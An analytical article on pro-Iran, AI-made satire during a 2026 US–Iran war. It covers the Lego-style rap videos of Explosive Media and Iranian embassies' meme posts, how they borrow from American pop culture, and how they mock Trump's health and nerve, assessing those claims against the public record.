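# Pro-Iran AI Propaganda and American Pop Culture in the 2026 War

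## The war and the two streams of pro-Iran content

During Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel, Iranian embassies and pro-Iran video makers published large amounts of English-language satire on Western social media, much of it made with generative AI. They borrowed from American films, toys and political quarrels, and mocked President Donald Trump most often. Most of the material that drew press attention dates from March to May 2026. Journalists and researchers still disagree about who controlled the video makers, whether such mockery counts as disinformation, and whether it changed any American minds.

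### The war

The war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli airstrikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and neighbouring states allied with Washington. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which Gulf oil reaches the open sea. Within the first two weeks, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 175 people. On 12 March, Iran's embassy in The Hague posted a memorial to 168 schoolchildren (reproduced in 404 Media, 2026). Video makers repeatedly referred to the Minab deaths.

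In late March and early April Trump threatened to destroy Iranian infrastructure, including power plants and bridges, unless Tehran reopened the strait. On 7 April he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if there was no agreement. That evening, Washington time, the two governments accepted a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had brokered, and both declared victory. Talks in Islamabad broke down on 12 April, and the United States then imposed a naval blockade on Iran. On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely but kept the blockade.

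In June the two presidents signed an interim deal and Washington lifted the blockade, but fighting resumed on 8 July and the US military reimposed the blockade within a week (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By mid-November the two sides were deadlocked, according to *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026), with Trump relying on the blockade instead of renewed bombing and Tehran waiting for Washington to move first. On 4 December Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, while tankers there came under further attack.

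### Videos and embassy posts

Pro-Iran content reached Western audiences in two streams. One consists of short animated videos. Their best-known maker is Explosive Media, an Iran-based group first called Akhbar Enfejari (Persian for "Explosive News"). The group started in 2025 with short commentary videos and later turned to animation in the style of *The Lego Movie*, usually with a rap soundtrack. *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative* (McNeil, 2026) describes a clip in which an Iranian commander raps about American bases while Trump falls into a bullseye built of "Epstein files", the US government's investigative records on the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Smaller accounts such as PersiaBoi and Southern Punk worked in the same style.

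IranWire is right that the official state broadcasters did not produce the Lego videos, which it attributes to groups of this kind, but the state was involved from the start. bne IntelliNews' *Iran fights propaganda war with Lego Trump and AI rap* (2026) traces the campaign's first video to Revayat-e Fath, a state-run institute, which released it shortly after the strikes of 28 February. Explosive Media calls itself independent, but several analysts doubt this.

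The other stream comes from Iranian embassies and officials, mainly on X. Before the war, the embassies' accounts were dull. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima describes posts about visiting trade delegations and new agricultural programmes. Once the fighting started, embassies in Ghana, Zimbabwe and a handful of other countries began posting jokes. On 13 April, the embassy in Thailand posted "Open the strait or I will covfefe", a reference to a garbled word Trump tweeted in his first term. When Trump spoke of "joint control" of the strait, the embassy in South Africa responded with a photograph of a car dashboard with two steering wheels. *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup*, by Sima Aghazadeh for the Middle East Institute, NUS, collects several such posts. One used a picture of a blank-faced dog to represent everyone who had stayed up on 7 April waiting for Iranian civilisation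 to end.

Embassy posts appear under the government's name and flag, while viewers of a Lego video usually do not know who made it. Many of the embassy jokes are also made without AI, using only plain text or an ordinary photograph. But the two streams overlap. Embassies and state media reposted the video makers' clips, and the embassy in The Hague shared an AI-made parody of Pixar's *Inside Out* in which creatures inside Trump's head order him to lie.

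### Slop, slopaganda and related terms

AI slop is low-quality material mass-produced with generative AI. McNeil dates the term's wide use to 2025, when people applied it to the glut of imperfect images that circulated during that year's shorter war between Israel and Iran. In the same year, the philosophers Mark Alfano and Michał Klincewicz coined "slopaganda" for AI-generated political propaganda. Their paper with Amir Ebrahimi Fard, which Kantz Feder (2026) quotes in *The Offline Origins of Iranian 'Slopaganda'*, defines it as "unwanted, high-volume, often AI-generated content" meant to manipulate beliefs for political ends.

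The definition fits the Iranian material imperfectly, since many people wanted these videos and shared them because they enjoyed them. "Slop" also implies carelessness, and the propaganda scholar Emma Briant told the BBC that the word was too weak for clips this sophisticated. The word works best when it describes the videos' method and purpose, not their quality.

Propaganda is communication that aims to win support for a political cause, and it can be true, false or a joke. Disinformation is a narrower term for false content spread with intent to deceive. A deepfake is an AI-made image, sound or video meant to pass as a real recording. A Lego video of a sweating plastic Trump is obviously not news footage, so it is not a deepfake, although its account of the causes of the war may still be false.

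Trolling means provoking or ridiculing a target in public to get a reaction and an audience. Shitposting means posting crude, absurd or ironic content to drive engagement. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, uses the word to describe the embassies' style. An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion in another country. It may be open or covert, so an embassy can take part in one under its own name. Such operations often use wedge issues, which divide people who would otherwise be on the same side. For Trump's voters, one such issue was whether the war served Israel more than the United States.

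The coverage often measures success by reach (how often a platform displays a piece of content) and engagement (the number of likes, shares and comments it gets), though neither measures whether the content changed anyone's mind.

### From martyrs to memes

For decades the Islamic Republic's propaganda drew its imagery from Shia martyrdom and the 1979 revolution. The central story of Shia martyrdom is the death of Husayn ibn Ali, the Prophet Muhammad's grandson, at Karbala in 680, which Shia Muslims remember as the killing of a just man by a tyrant. The report in To Vima likens the revolution's anti-American symbolism to Soviet poster art. RTÉ describes older wartime propaganda as formal, centralised and instantly recognisable as propaganda.

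This style "didn't travel well", according to the same To Vima article. Images of martyrdom move people who grew up with Karbala, but not most Americans. Viewers who recognise state propaganda at a glance are also on guard before it has made its point. Conventional news outlets were no alternative. Narges Bajoghli, an expert on Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, said in The Irish Times' *Iran has unleashed Gen Z tech warriors to ridicule the Trump administration* (2026) that the Iranians knew they could not influence the American mainstream media, which had portrayed their country as a terrorist state for almost 50 years. They had a chance on social media.

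Bajoghli is the main source for how the change came about, and she has had unusual access. According to a CIA review of her book *Iran Reframed*, she took four years to secure introductions, then spent five more making regular research visits to Iran. She studied the directors, producers, editors and film students around the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's dominant military and political force. The older ones were veterans of the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s who later founded or worked for media companies close to the Guard.

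According to Bajoghli in Equator's *Everything is Shock and Awesome*, Iran's leaders saw that their messages were failing, and about a decade ago the IRGC began to invest in production companies that could speak to a younger, more globalised audience. The veterans resisted, telling younger filmmakers that their work was not "serious enough". Then American and Israeli attacks killed many of the older generation, and the survivors gave the younger producers what she calls a green light. These producers had grown up watching Iranian-backed forces outlast the United States in Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, and they preferred to show Iran as a victor rather than a martyr. Many had also learned what spreads online by running social-media campaigns for businesses in their spare time.

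Her statements differ slightly on the timing. In the To Vima article, the old guard's resistance ends with the outbreak of war in February, while in Equator she attributes its end to killings over the previous 18 months. The longer span fits the record better, since Explosive Media was already publishing in early 2025. The war seems to have sped up a handover that had already begun. Her account also relies on the view of the younger producers, who have some interest in saying that their elders held them back and turned out to be wrong.

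Rachel Kantz Feder, a historian of Iran at Tel Aviv University, sees "more continuity than rupture". She points to the late Nader Talebzadeh, a media personality with links to the IRGC, who worked for years with the Russian ultranationalist Aleksandr Dugin to court American and European activists, academics and alternative journalists from both the far right and the radical left. The invitation and agenda for one of their conferences, held in Mashhad, Iran, in 2018, survive because a German far-right politician filed them with the European Union as an ethics disclosure. The programme included claims that Zionists controlled American foreign policy, that Western elites practised "satanism", and that Israel was responsible for the 9/11 attacks. Kantz Feder finds the same motifs in a March 2026 video that links Epstein to Baal, an ancient deity who stands for moral decay. A month earlier, crowds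 at state-organised rallies in Iran burned effigies of Baal.

The resemblance is strong, and Kantz Feder adds that people with reported links to those rallies had attended the Mashhad conference. This does not show that the makers of the Lego videos took their plots from the conference, because the same conspiracy theories were circulating widely among Americans. Her argument and Bajoghli's are also less opposed than they look, since Kantz Feder traces the storylines and Bajoghli explains who now tells them and in what style. Some references to the martyrs remain. Explosive Media told Al Jazeera that the green and red in its animations follow Shia tradition, with green for Husayn's struggle and red for the oppressor.

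### Why a small team could keep up with the news

Enemies of the United States also mocked it during the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. They scattered leaflets and cartoons and broadcast by radio to American troops, but 404 Media notes that little of this reached the public at home. Lego propaganda also predates the 2026 war. China released a Lego-style short about the American response to Covid in 2020, and in 2025, before an election in Moldova, Russian propagandists circulated pictures of fake Lego sets showing soldiers' funerals. 404 Media considers the "speed and scale" of the 2026 propaganda new.

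Generative AI speeds up production by removing steps. In conventional computer animation, artists build a digital model of every figure and set, give the figures joints, move them, light the scene and render it frame by frame. *Building magic with LEGO*, an article in the advertising trade magazine *shots*, describes a 3D Lego film that took three months to produce, even though Lego supplied many of the digital models. With generative tools, a maker types a description or supplies a still picture and gets back a few seconds of video. A chatbot can draft the lyrics, a music generator can perform them, and an ordinary editing app can join the pieces. If an attempt fails, the maker changes the wording and tries again. A few people sharing these jobs can publish a video about a morning's headline the same day.

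Video has also become cheaper to make. *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an agency used AI to make a commercial for the company Kalshi for less than $2,000. The Middle East Institute at NUS says that a team of fewer than ten young Iranians made the Lego clips with off-the-shelf AI models and consumer apps. Explosive Media told the Associated Press that its members used their own laptops, but 404 Media could not establish which programs they used.

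Professional filmmakers are more cautious about these savings. One of the makers of the science-fiction film *Prospect* told GeekWire that a single usable shot might take 1,000 attempts, and that AI is not always cheaper. But a clip for a phone screen can meet a much lower standard than a cinema film. The Lego style probably helps, since painted faces and stiff limbs hide errors that would spoil a human actor. The team behind the three-month film also had to follow rules about how far a Lego limb can bend, which Explosive Media did not have to do.

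AI explains much less about the embassies' posts. On 8 April, the first day of the ceasefire, Iran's embassy in South Africa posted "Say hello to the new world superpower" beside an Iranian flag. Diplomats already had the technology to make such a post ten years earlier, but by 2026 they felt freer to publish it.

Besides cheap tools, the makers of pro-Iran content had help understanding their audience. The BBC's report on Explosive Media, which Marketing Magazine carried as *We Spoke To The Man Making Viral Lego-Style AI Videos For Iran*, says the tools were trained largely on Western data and so produce "culturally appropriate" content, which authoritarian states had lacked when they tried to address the West. The makers could also learn from slop producers in other countries. Content that reaches Americans earns more from social-media advertising, and 404 Media describes how these producers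 have spent years studying what Americans respond to and teaching it to others. Inside Iran, the main constraint was internet access, because the government had imposed a near-total blackout at the start of the war and let only selected users through.

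## Lego, Marvel and Forrest Gump: how the videos use American culture

Cheap tools and an internet connection let a small team publish quickly, but the jokes also had to make sense to Americans. McNeil (2026), in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, calls the memes "fluent not just in English but in American culture and trolling". Several other analysts of the campaign also use the word "fluent", usually without defining it.

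### Fluency and translation

Cultural fluency here means using a reference as its own audience would, so that the joke works without explanation. Translation only requires getting the words right. When Trump set an 8 p.m. deadline for destroying Iranian civilisation, Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe asked him to move it to the early afternoon or, if possible, to between one and two in the morning. Sikora and Bodnar (2026), in *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, count this among the embassies' viral posts. The joke is that the embassy treats a threat as a diary appointment, which doesn't depend on American culture and would be just as funny in Portuguese.

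The "covfefe" post from the embassy in Thailand would not work in translation. Its author turned Trump's old typing error into a verb and ended with "Thank you for your attention to this matter", which Trump uses to end many of his own posts. An American who follows politics would recognise both. The media scholar Nikki Akhavan, quoted in iChongqing's *How Iran Turned Social Media into a Battlefield Against Trump*, describes the embassies' replies as a conversation with the US administration "in the administration's own language".

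Bajoghli told Equator that when media people close to the IRGC tried Western idioms a few years ago, there was a "visible seam" and viewers could feel the effort. She thinks the current makers are native to Western visual culture because they grew up with the same films and meme formats. Mahsa Alimardani of the human-rights group WITNESS gives institutions more of the credit. She told McNeil that the people behind the memes know which pop-culture references appeal to Americans. Both could be right, since the IRGC paid for production companies and young people staffed them.

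Much of what the embassies share, however, is other people's work, including a "Blockade" song by a German comedy creator, according to EBU's *Slopaganda*, an analysis by Europe's public broadcasters. Some of the embassies' fluency in American culture therefore comes from good judgement about which jokes to repost, and their diplomats may not be able to write such jokes themselves. The Iranian journalist Mahsa Aminolahi adds that the message is the one she heard growing up in Iran, and that only the packaging has changed.

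### The taco clip

On the evening of 7 April, minutes after Trump announced that he would not destroy Iranian civilisation, members of Explosive Media were finishing a new Lego-style video, according to Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026). They posted it on X with a caption that said Trump had surrendered and "TACO will always remain TACO", as The Standard's *Lego style memes troll Trump after fragile US Iran truce* reports. A financial columnist coined TACO, short for "Trump always chickens out", in 2025, when Trump repeatedly announced tariffs and then retreated from them.

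One shot shows a toy Trump huddling with Gulf Arab leaders, presenting America's partners in the region as fellow conspirators. In another, he throws a chair at his generals. Anyone can recognise this as a tantrum, and the first shot doesn't depend on American culture either.

In one scene, Iranian commanders press a big red button labelled "Back to the Stone Age", and destruction spreads across the Middle East. The scene relies on viewers knowing that Trump had threatened to send Iran back to the Stone Age, a phrase Americans have linked with bombing since the Vietnam War. The makers put his words on an Iranian button so that the threat comes from Iran instead.

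The best-known shot shows Trump sitting on the ground in tears before a white flag, eating a taco. iChongqing describes it as part of a widely circulated ceasefire clip, which appears to be this video. Viewers anywhere can understand the flag, but the taco seems like an odd choice of food unless they know the acronym TACO, "Trump Always Chickens Out." For viewers who do, it implies that Trump surrendered because he lost his nerve.

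The makers thus imply that one side capitulated in the ceasefire because it feared Iranian strength. They offer no argument for this. In fact, both governments had accepted the truce, and Iran had suffered heavy losses. "Always" is also a prediction, and the American blockade soon made it look doubtful.

Explosive Media built another ceasefire joke in a similar way. Trump holds up a sign reading "VICTORY!", and the camera moves to reveal the rest of it, "I am a loser". Brandt (2026), in *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard*, notes that Trump's trousers are on fire. The flames allude to "liar, liar, pants on fire", which English-speaking children chant to accuse someone of lying. The makers told Al Jazeera that with "loser" they had turned one of Trump's own insults against him. Viewers can get the joke on the sign without knowing the chant or Trump's habits. The makers added references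 to jokes that work without them, which probably helped the clips spread beyond the United States.

### Films and cartoons

The embassies' film and cartoon jokes require very different amounts of knowledge. The embassy in South Africa reshared a *Tom and Jerry* picture about Washington's failure to reopen the strait by force. Oneindia's *Iran Uses Tom and Jerry Meme to Mock US* dates the post to 23 March 2026 and describes the picture as a cat-and-mouse chase, but ThePrint's *Iran's consulates have meme game in war with US* (2026) describes it more exactly, with the cat swinging a bat labelled "Strait of Hormuz" at a bulldog draped in the American flag. In the cartoons the bulldog usually thrashes the cat, so a fan sees a weaker animal that has finally found a weapon. Everyone else can get the point from the label and the flag, as in an old newspaper cartoon. The embassy added that the strait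 was open to everyone except enemies.

On 13 April, just after the Islamabad talks had failed, the same embassy posted a picture of Trump as a pirate stuck in the middle of the sea, with a caption about "the miserable pirates of the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz" (NDTV, 2026). Another Iranian embassy made a mock film poster titled "Pirates of the Hormuz", according to Business Today's *How Iran continues to triumph in trolling Trump* (2026). To Vima describes a Lego-style version in which American ships sink as they try to blockade Iranian ports. All three portray the naval blockade as piracy.

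The reference is slightly awkward because the audience of *Pirates of the Caribbean* sides with the pirates. Captain Jack Sparrow, who blunders through every crisis and survives, is a flattering part for Trump. "Miserable" also reads like a translated insult. People shared the joke anyway, which suggests that a recognisable title can get a post shared even if its author has not thought hard about the film.

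An AI-made clip shared by Iran's embassy in Hungary uses its source better. New Kerala's *Iranian Embassy Mocks Trump with AI Parody of Hormuz Chokepoint* describes Trump trying to steer a vehicle resembling a Tesla Cybertruck through a narrow passage and getting stuck. The scene comes from *Austin Powers*, in which the hero wedges a small cart across a corridor and shunts it uselessly back and forth. The corridor is a good stand-in for the Strait of Hormuz, and the joke in both the film and the clip is that the driver has got himself into a place he cannot get out of.

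The posts based on Spider-Man and *Forrest Gump* are harder to assess because the writers who mention them don't describe them or say which accounts published them or when. Sikora and Bodnar list both among the diplomats' references, and Brandt mentions *Forrest Gump*. A better-documented borrowing from Marvel is a clip in which Epstein takes over Trump's body like Venom, the alien parasite from the Spider-Man stories.

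After the United States killed the IRGC general Qasem Soleimani in 2020, the cleric Shahab Moradi complained on Iranian television that America had no real heroes to strike in return. "Are we supposed to take out Spider-Man and SpongeBob?" he asked, according to 404 Media. Six years later, Iran's consulate in Hyderabad, India, shared a 45-second video that borrows from SpongeBob. Gujarat Samachar's *Iran shares AI video mocking Trump as ceasefire talks face uncertainty* (2026) describes the video, in which Trump and Vice President JD Vance wait at a negotiating table for Iranians who never come. A "2,000 years later" card in the style of the cartoon marks the passing of time.

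Sometimes an American official supplied the material. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth recited a passage from the film *Pulp Fiction* onstage as a prayer, a Lego-style video mocking him appeared within a day, according to EBU.

Some of the references were Indian. On the day of the pirate post, the consulate in Mumbai boasted about Iran's missile boats and ended with a Hindi film line meaning that this was only the trailer and the picture was still to come. NDTV's *Indian Memes Are GOAT* reports that the same consulate praised Indian memes as the greatest of all time after Iran mocked the blockade with a clip from the Hindi comedy *Dhamaal*. The diplomats in India were evidently choosing jokes for an Indian audience. A local audience does not explain why, on 9 September, the embassy in Tunisia taunted Trump over a captured underwater drone with a picture of the Indian actor Akshay Kumar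 pretending to cry (The Week, 2026). The embassy seems to have picked a funny face that was already circulating online. Sikora and Bodnar's broader description, fluency in Western and internet culture, therefore fits the embassies better than fluency in American culture alone.

### Why the videos use rap

Most of the Lego-style videos have a rap soundtrack, often a diss track, in which a rapper insults a named rival and boasts of beating him. The form suits a government that wants to mock one man and claim victory over him. The rapping commander tells Trump, "Now we turning every base into a bed of stone." Leaving out "are" follows the grammar of African American English, and a literal translator would probably have added it. Salon (2026) quotes another lyric, in which the rapper asks Hegseth, "Think you a crusader?", and then calls him an infidel. The joke works because Hegseth is fond of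 crusader imagery and Americans expect a Muslim militant to call a Christian an "infidel". A chatbot could have written these lines, so they do not prove that the makers know American speech well.

Salon considers hip-hop a world language, like Lego. Word In Black (2026) argues that hip-hop makes propaganda feel like ordinary internet culture. It quotes A.D. Carson, a hip-hop scholar at the University of Virginia, who compares the clips to a funhouse mirror that turns politicians into goofy villains. Listeners expect exaggeration in a diss track and are unlikely to check its facts. Rap also fits a lot of words into a short video, and the makers can use images to make accusations that the lyrics leave out. In a clip Brandt describes, the singer warns that "the secrets are leaking" without saying whose, while Trump tumbles through a storm of Epstein documents. These interpretations are sensible,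 but none is based on comparing the same video with and without rap.

### Why Lego

The makers say they use Lego because everyone knows it. A representative of Explosive Media told the BBC that the style was "a world language", and Salon agrees, noting that the bricks are among the world's best-selling toys. To Vima calls the style a universal design language and adds that many viewers will have seen *The Lego Movie* or its spin-offs. Lego is as familiar in Iran as elsewhere, according to Claus Valling Pedersen, a researcher in Iranian culture at the University of Copenhagen whom EBU cites.

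404 Media supports this explanation by comparing the Lego videos with the White House's war memes, which mixed footage of airstrikes with *Call of Duty* and a cheat code from *Grand Theft Auto*. Viewers who had never played those games would miss much of the joke. Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy told the outlet that the White House videos resembled "group-chat in-jokes". The people who made them were obviously fluent in American culture, but the size of a video's audience also depends on how many people share its references.

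Recognisability is the best-supported explanation for the use of Lego, since nobody disputes the toy's fame and the makers themselves give it as their reason. It is less clear how much the style contributed to the videos' success. According to RRM Canada's *Explosive Media* (2026), an assessment by a Canadian government unit that tracks foreign information operations, the group published one-minute videos in Farsi with human presenters until March, and few people watched. On 7 March it switched to Lego-style animation in English, and views rose quickly. Nobody can separate the effect of the Lego style from other causes, because the language, the presenters and the format all changed at once, in the second week of a war that the whole world was following. Russian and Iranian state media also promoted the first Lego-style video within 12 hours.

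A second explanation is that a child's toy makes violence easier to watch. The videos show dying children and fighter jets, according to the BBC report in Marketing Magazine. Many people would scroll past a realistic picture of a dead child but might keep watching a plastic one, especially with a joke and a beat. Pedersen thinks the toy's innocence suits a story of good against evil, and Bajoghli notes that *The Lego Movie* is already about resistance to a tyrant. Brandt says such content "lands as entertainment before it registers as political messaging". The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, cited by RRM Canada, similarly credits the humour with drawing in people who would otherwise have ignored material about the war. These experts agree, but they are inferring how viewers react. A proper test would show viewers the same scene in Lego and in a realistic style.

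The third explanation, that toy figures slip past platforms' automated filters, has the least evidence. It is plausible, because software trained to find gore or realistic fakes might not flag a burning plastic soldier. Yet RRM Canada found that platforms frequently removed the videos for breaking their terms of service. YouTube closed Explosive Media's channel, telling The National (2026) that it had violated rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams. YouTube was not ruling on violent imagery, so the closure does not show whether a filter can recognise bloodshed in Lego, only that the style did not keep the channel online.

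Chinese and Russian propagandists had already used Lego-style imagery. The Chinese short about Covid, *Once Upon a Virus*, used toy figures to show the Statue of Liberty dismissing Chinese warnings. The fake Russian sets shocked by depicting a soldier's funeral instead of the fire station or castle a buyer would expect. Iranian state media had released their own Lego-style video in 2025, featuring Trump, Netanyahu and Satan, according to We Got This Covered's *Iran just used Lego to go after Donald Trump, and it's jaw-dropping*. Ars Technica judges Explosive Media's work more sophisticated and more carefully scripted than the government's earlier attempts, so the writing may deserve at least as much credit as the Lego style.

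### Colours most Americans would miss

The videos' green and red, which Explosive Media traces to Shia tradition, fit the idea of cultural fluency less well. In ta'ziyeh, the Shia passion plays about Karbala, actors on Husayn's side wear green and his enemies wear red. An American viewer is more likely to associate red with danger or the Republican Party, and to see no meaning in the green.

The colours are therefore a Shia reference inside an American-style joke, and viewers who miss the reference can still follow the joke. This is consistent with Bajoghli's comment to Equator that viewers need to know nothing about Shia Islam to understand the new videos. But she also said that invocations of Karbala were gone from material for Western audiences, which is too strong if the makers are describing their work accurately. Their own account is the only evidence that the colours were meant as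 a religious reference. Green and red are also the colours of Iran's flag, and the group may have added the religious meaning afterwards.

If they did intend it, the most likely audience was at home. Explosive Media still publishes in Farsi on Telegram, where followers would understand the colours without explanation. RRM Canada found a mixture of Lego-style animation and human presenters there.

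## Mockery of Trump's health, age and nerve

Viewers could follow the jokes about Trump's body and temperament without knowing films or Shia drama. Some point to a visible sign, such as a bruise, that anyone can check against a photograph. Others insinuate an illness, which would take a doctor to diagnose. The rest ridicule his character, especially his courage, with claims that no record could settle, such as that he is a loser.

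| Item | What it shows | Real, AI-made or unclear | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes about Trump's right hand, by 9 April | Bruising on the back of the hand | AI-made memes about a real bruise | Points at something visible |
| Embassy in Australia, 7 April | A call for mental health checks on presidential candidates | Written joke; origin of the attached media unclear | Insinuates illness |
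| Embassy in Thailand, date unclear | Trump seeming to fall asleep at his desk | Unclear | Points at drowsiness, insinuates decline |
| Embassy in Ghana, 27 April | Aides deciding not to wake Trump | AI-made animation | Ridicules his claims of victory |
| Consulate in Hyderabad, August | Trump looking drowsy at a White House event | Real footage, joking caption | Points at drowsiness, ridicules his claims of victory |
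| Lego-style chessboard video | Trump covered in sweat | AI-made animation | Ridicules his nerve |
| "Khamenei again" | The word "L-O-S-E-R" and Trump's gravestone | AI-made animation | Ridicules his character, perhaps threatens him |

### The bruised hand

By 9 April, pro-Iran memes had referred to the bruising on the back of Trump's right hand, according to McNeil. The bruising is real and visible in a photograph from August 2025, and Trump often covers it with makeup.

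In a report on a medical exam of 26 May 2026, Trump's physician, Sean Barbabella, attributed the bruising to "minor soft tissue irritation related to frequent handshaking", according to ABC News' *Trump's physician says the president is in 'excellent health'* (2026). He also called it a common and harmless effect of taking aspirin, and recommended a lower dose. The report noted slight swelling in the lower legs, which the White House had attributed in 2025 to chronic venous insufficiency, a common condition in older people that makes blood pool in the legs.

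The explanation is plausible, since aspirin slows clotting. But it comes from the president's own doctor, and no law requires a president to publish full medical records. Critics had complained that Trump's earlier reports gave little detail, and some medical experts doubted the figures in them. In August the cardiologist Jonathan Reiner questioned the bruises, the swelling and Trump's apparent tiredness, according to The Yeshiva World's *TRUMP HEALTH QUESTIONS* (2026).

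Trump's health has stayed in the news. *Trump's Health Under Fresh Scrutiny After Oval Office Close-Up* (Ornedo, 2026) describes his bruised hands at a meeting with Azerbaijan's president on 1 December. *New health questions fly as mystery bandage appears on Trump's bruised hand* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that a bandage appeared on his right hand two days later, partway through a day of travel and handshakes. A meme that only shows the bruise is accurate, but it leaves viewers to guess at the cause, as many Americans had been doing for months.

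### Asleep at the desk

Iran's embassy in Thailand posted a clip of Trump appearing to fall asleep at his Oval Office desk. To Vima mentions the clip without dating it or saying whether it was genuine. The embassy may not have made it, since EBU found its account often reshared other people's memes.

Both real and doctored footage of such a scene exists. On 23 April, during a televised announcement about drug prices, Trump's eyes closed fully, reopened and fluttered shut again, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Appears to Doze Off During Live Oval Office Event*. The same day, a self-described meme account on X posted a video in which his head hits the desk, with a caption that began "BREAKING". Malashenko (2026), in *EDITED Video Of Trump Falling Asleep On Resolute Desk Is NOT Real*, found that someone had altered the footage, probably with AI. No published source connects either version to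 the embassy's post.

If the embassy used genuine footage, the only dispute is whether Trump was asleep or just had his eyes closed. Americans had been arguing about this since before the war. Fortune (2025) reported that his eyes "fluttered and closed" more than two hours into a Cabinet meeting on 2 December 2025. In April 2026, people on X mocked him over a close-up from a panel in Las Vegas that showed him hunched in his chair with his eyes closed while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent praised him, according to Atlanta Black Star (2026).

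Trump's officials deny that he falls asleep. At a congressional hearing on 3 June, the Democrat Ted Lieu played video of that Cabinet meeting to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had been speaking beside Trump. "I've never seen him fall asleep," Rubio answered, according to *Asleep on the job?* (2026), a page from Lieu's office. When a clip from the Oval Office spread that week, White House spokesman Davis Ingle issued a denial, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump falls asleep during White House Oval Office briefing* (2026). Video can show how long Trump's eyes stay shut but not whether he is asleep, so a post that calls him asleep claims slightly more than the video shows.

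If the embassy used the version with the falling head, it spread a false claim, because that clip looks like news footage of an event that never happened.

The embassy in Ghana avoided the problem by making it obvious that its scene was invented. On 27 April it posted a Lego-style clip in which officials find Trump asleep in his office. The caption reads "He must be dreaming that he defeated Iran. Leave him sleeping" (NE Herald, 2026). The joke mocks Trump's repeated announcements of victory. NDTV's *Trump Says He's Winning The War. Iran Fires Back With Lego-Style AI* (2026) quotes a user who told the embassy that Trump was only a "loud and obnoxious" part of the country it was fighting, and that cartoons were not a winning strategy.

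In August the consulate in Hyderabad made almost the same joke with real footage instead of AI. Trump had looked drowsy at a White House event while Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, talked at length. *特朗普又昏昏欲睡，伊朗辛辣嘲讽* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the consulate reposted the video and commented that Trump was winning in his dreams but this gentleman kept waking him up.

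### Hints about his mind

On Easter Sunday, 5 April, Trump threatened Iran's power plants and bridges and told its leaders to "Open the Fuckin' Strait". Iranian embassies replied within a day, and Ben Ari collects their posts in *'Take it easy, tiger'*. The embassy in India told the "old man" to control himself, and the embassy in Austria advised parents to keep under-18s away from his rhetoric. The embassy in South Africa wrote "Seriously consider Amendment 25, Section 4", the part of the US constitution that lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to do the job.

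On 7 April Iran's embassy in Australia posted that "mental and psychological health evaluations" would now be necessary for American presidential candidates. *Iran Using Viral AI Lego Videos to Mock Trump Worldwide* (Racer, 2026) reproduces the post. The message implies that Trump would fail such an evaluation, but it names neither him nor a condition. Fact-checkers therefore have no claim to rate, and the embassy could say it was only proposing a reform.

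The public record offers some evidence against the hint. At the May exam Trump scored 30 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test for dementia and cognitive impairment, and his doctors had reported the same score in 2025 and 2018. But the embassies' main complaint was that he had threatened a country with destruction in crude, belligerent language, and a perfect score on the test does not rule out that kind of recklessness.

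Iranian officials later became less careful. In June the news outlet Drop Site reported, in a story NDTV also carried, that Tehran had added two senior psychologists to its negotiating effort after the April talks, to assess Trump's mental condition and help word the messages it sent him through mediators. Even if true, the report shows only that the Iranians found Trump hard to deal with, and Tehran had an obvious interest in people hearing it.

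On 28 August, just after Trump shared a picture of the Strait of Hormuz on Truth Social, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi in effect suggested that Trump had schizophrenia and needed round-the-clock supervision, according to The Yeshiva World's *IRAN ATTACKS TRUMP* (2026). This was close to a diagnosis based on a social media post, and nothing in the published medical reports supports it. It is probably the least defensible health claim in the campaign, and Gharibabadi made it under his own name, without a video.

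### An argument Americans were already having

The president's age was a familiar subject in American politics well before the war. Joe Biden had dropped out of the 2024 race because so many people thought he was too old, and Trump had mocked him for falling asleep on camera. Trump then became the oldest person elected president, and he turned 80 in June 2026. When his own eyes closed in public, critics revived the nickname "Sleepy Joe" independently of Iran.

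In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken during the two-week ceasefire in April, 51% of Americans, including 14% of Republicans, said Trump's mental sharpness had got worse over the past year, and only 26% called him even-tempered (Fortune, 2026). These figures show how many viewers would already have agreed with the joke. They measure opinion, not health, and do not show that Iranian posts had any effect.

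American politicians were also saying much of what the embassies said. *Following Trump's Iran social media post, could the 25th Amendment be invoked* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2026) reports that some Democratic lawmakers called for Trump's removal under the 25th Amendment after the Easter post. Some of his former supporters did too. The former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene called his threat to a whole civilisation "evil and madness" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The South African embassy's advice therefore matched a position that members of Congress already held. The embassies did not need to make a new claim about Trump's health, and repeating an American one probably sounded less foreign.

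### The Easter weekend rumours

A wave of false stories about Trump's health spread the same weekend, and Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) traced them for PolitiFact in *Fact-checking Trump health rumors over Easter weekend*. Trump made no public appearances from 2 to 5 April. Early on 4 April, users of Bluesky and Threads claimed that the main road to Walter Reed, the military hospital that treats presidents, was blocked. By midday the left-leaning commentator Ed Krassenstein had posted on X about "speculation" that Trump was there, and the post had 14.2 million views within two days.

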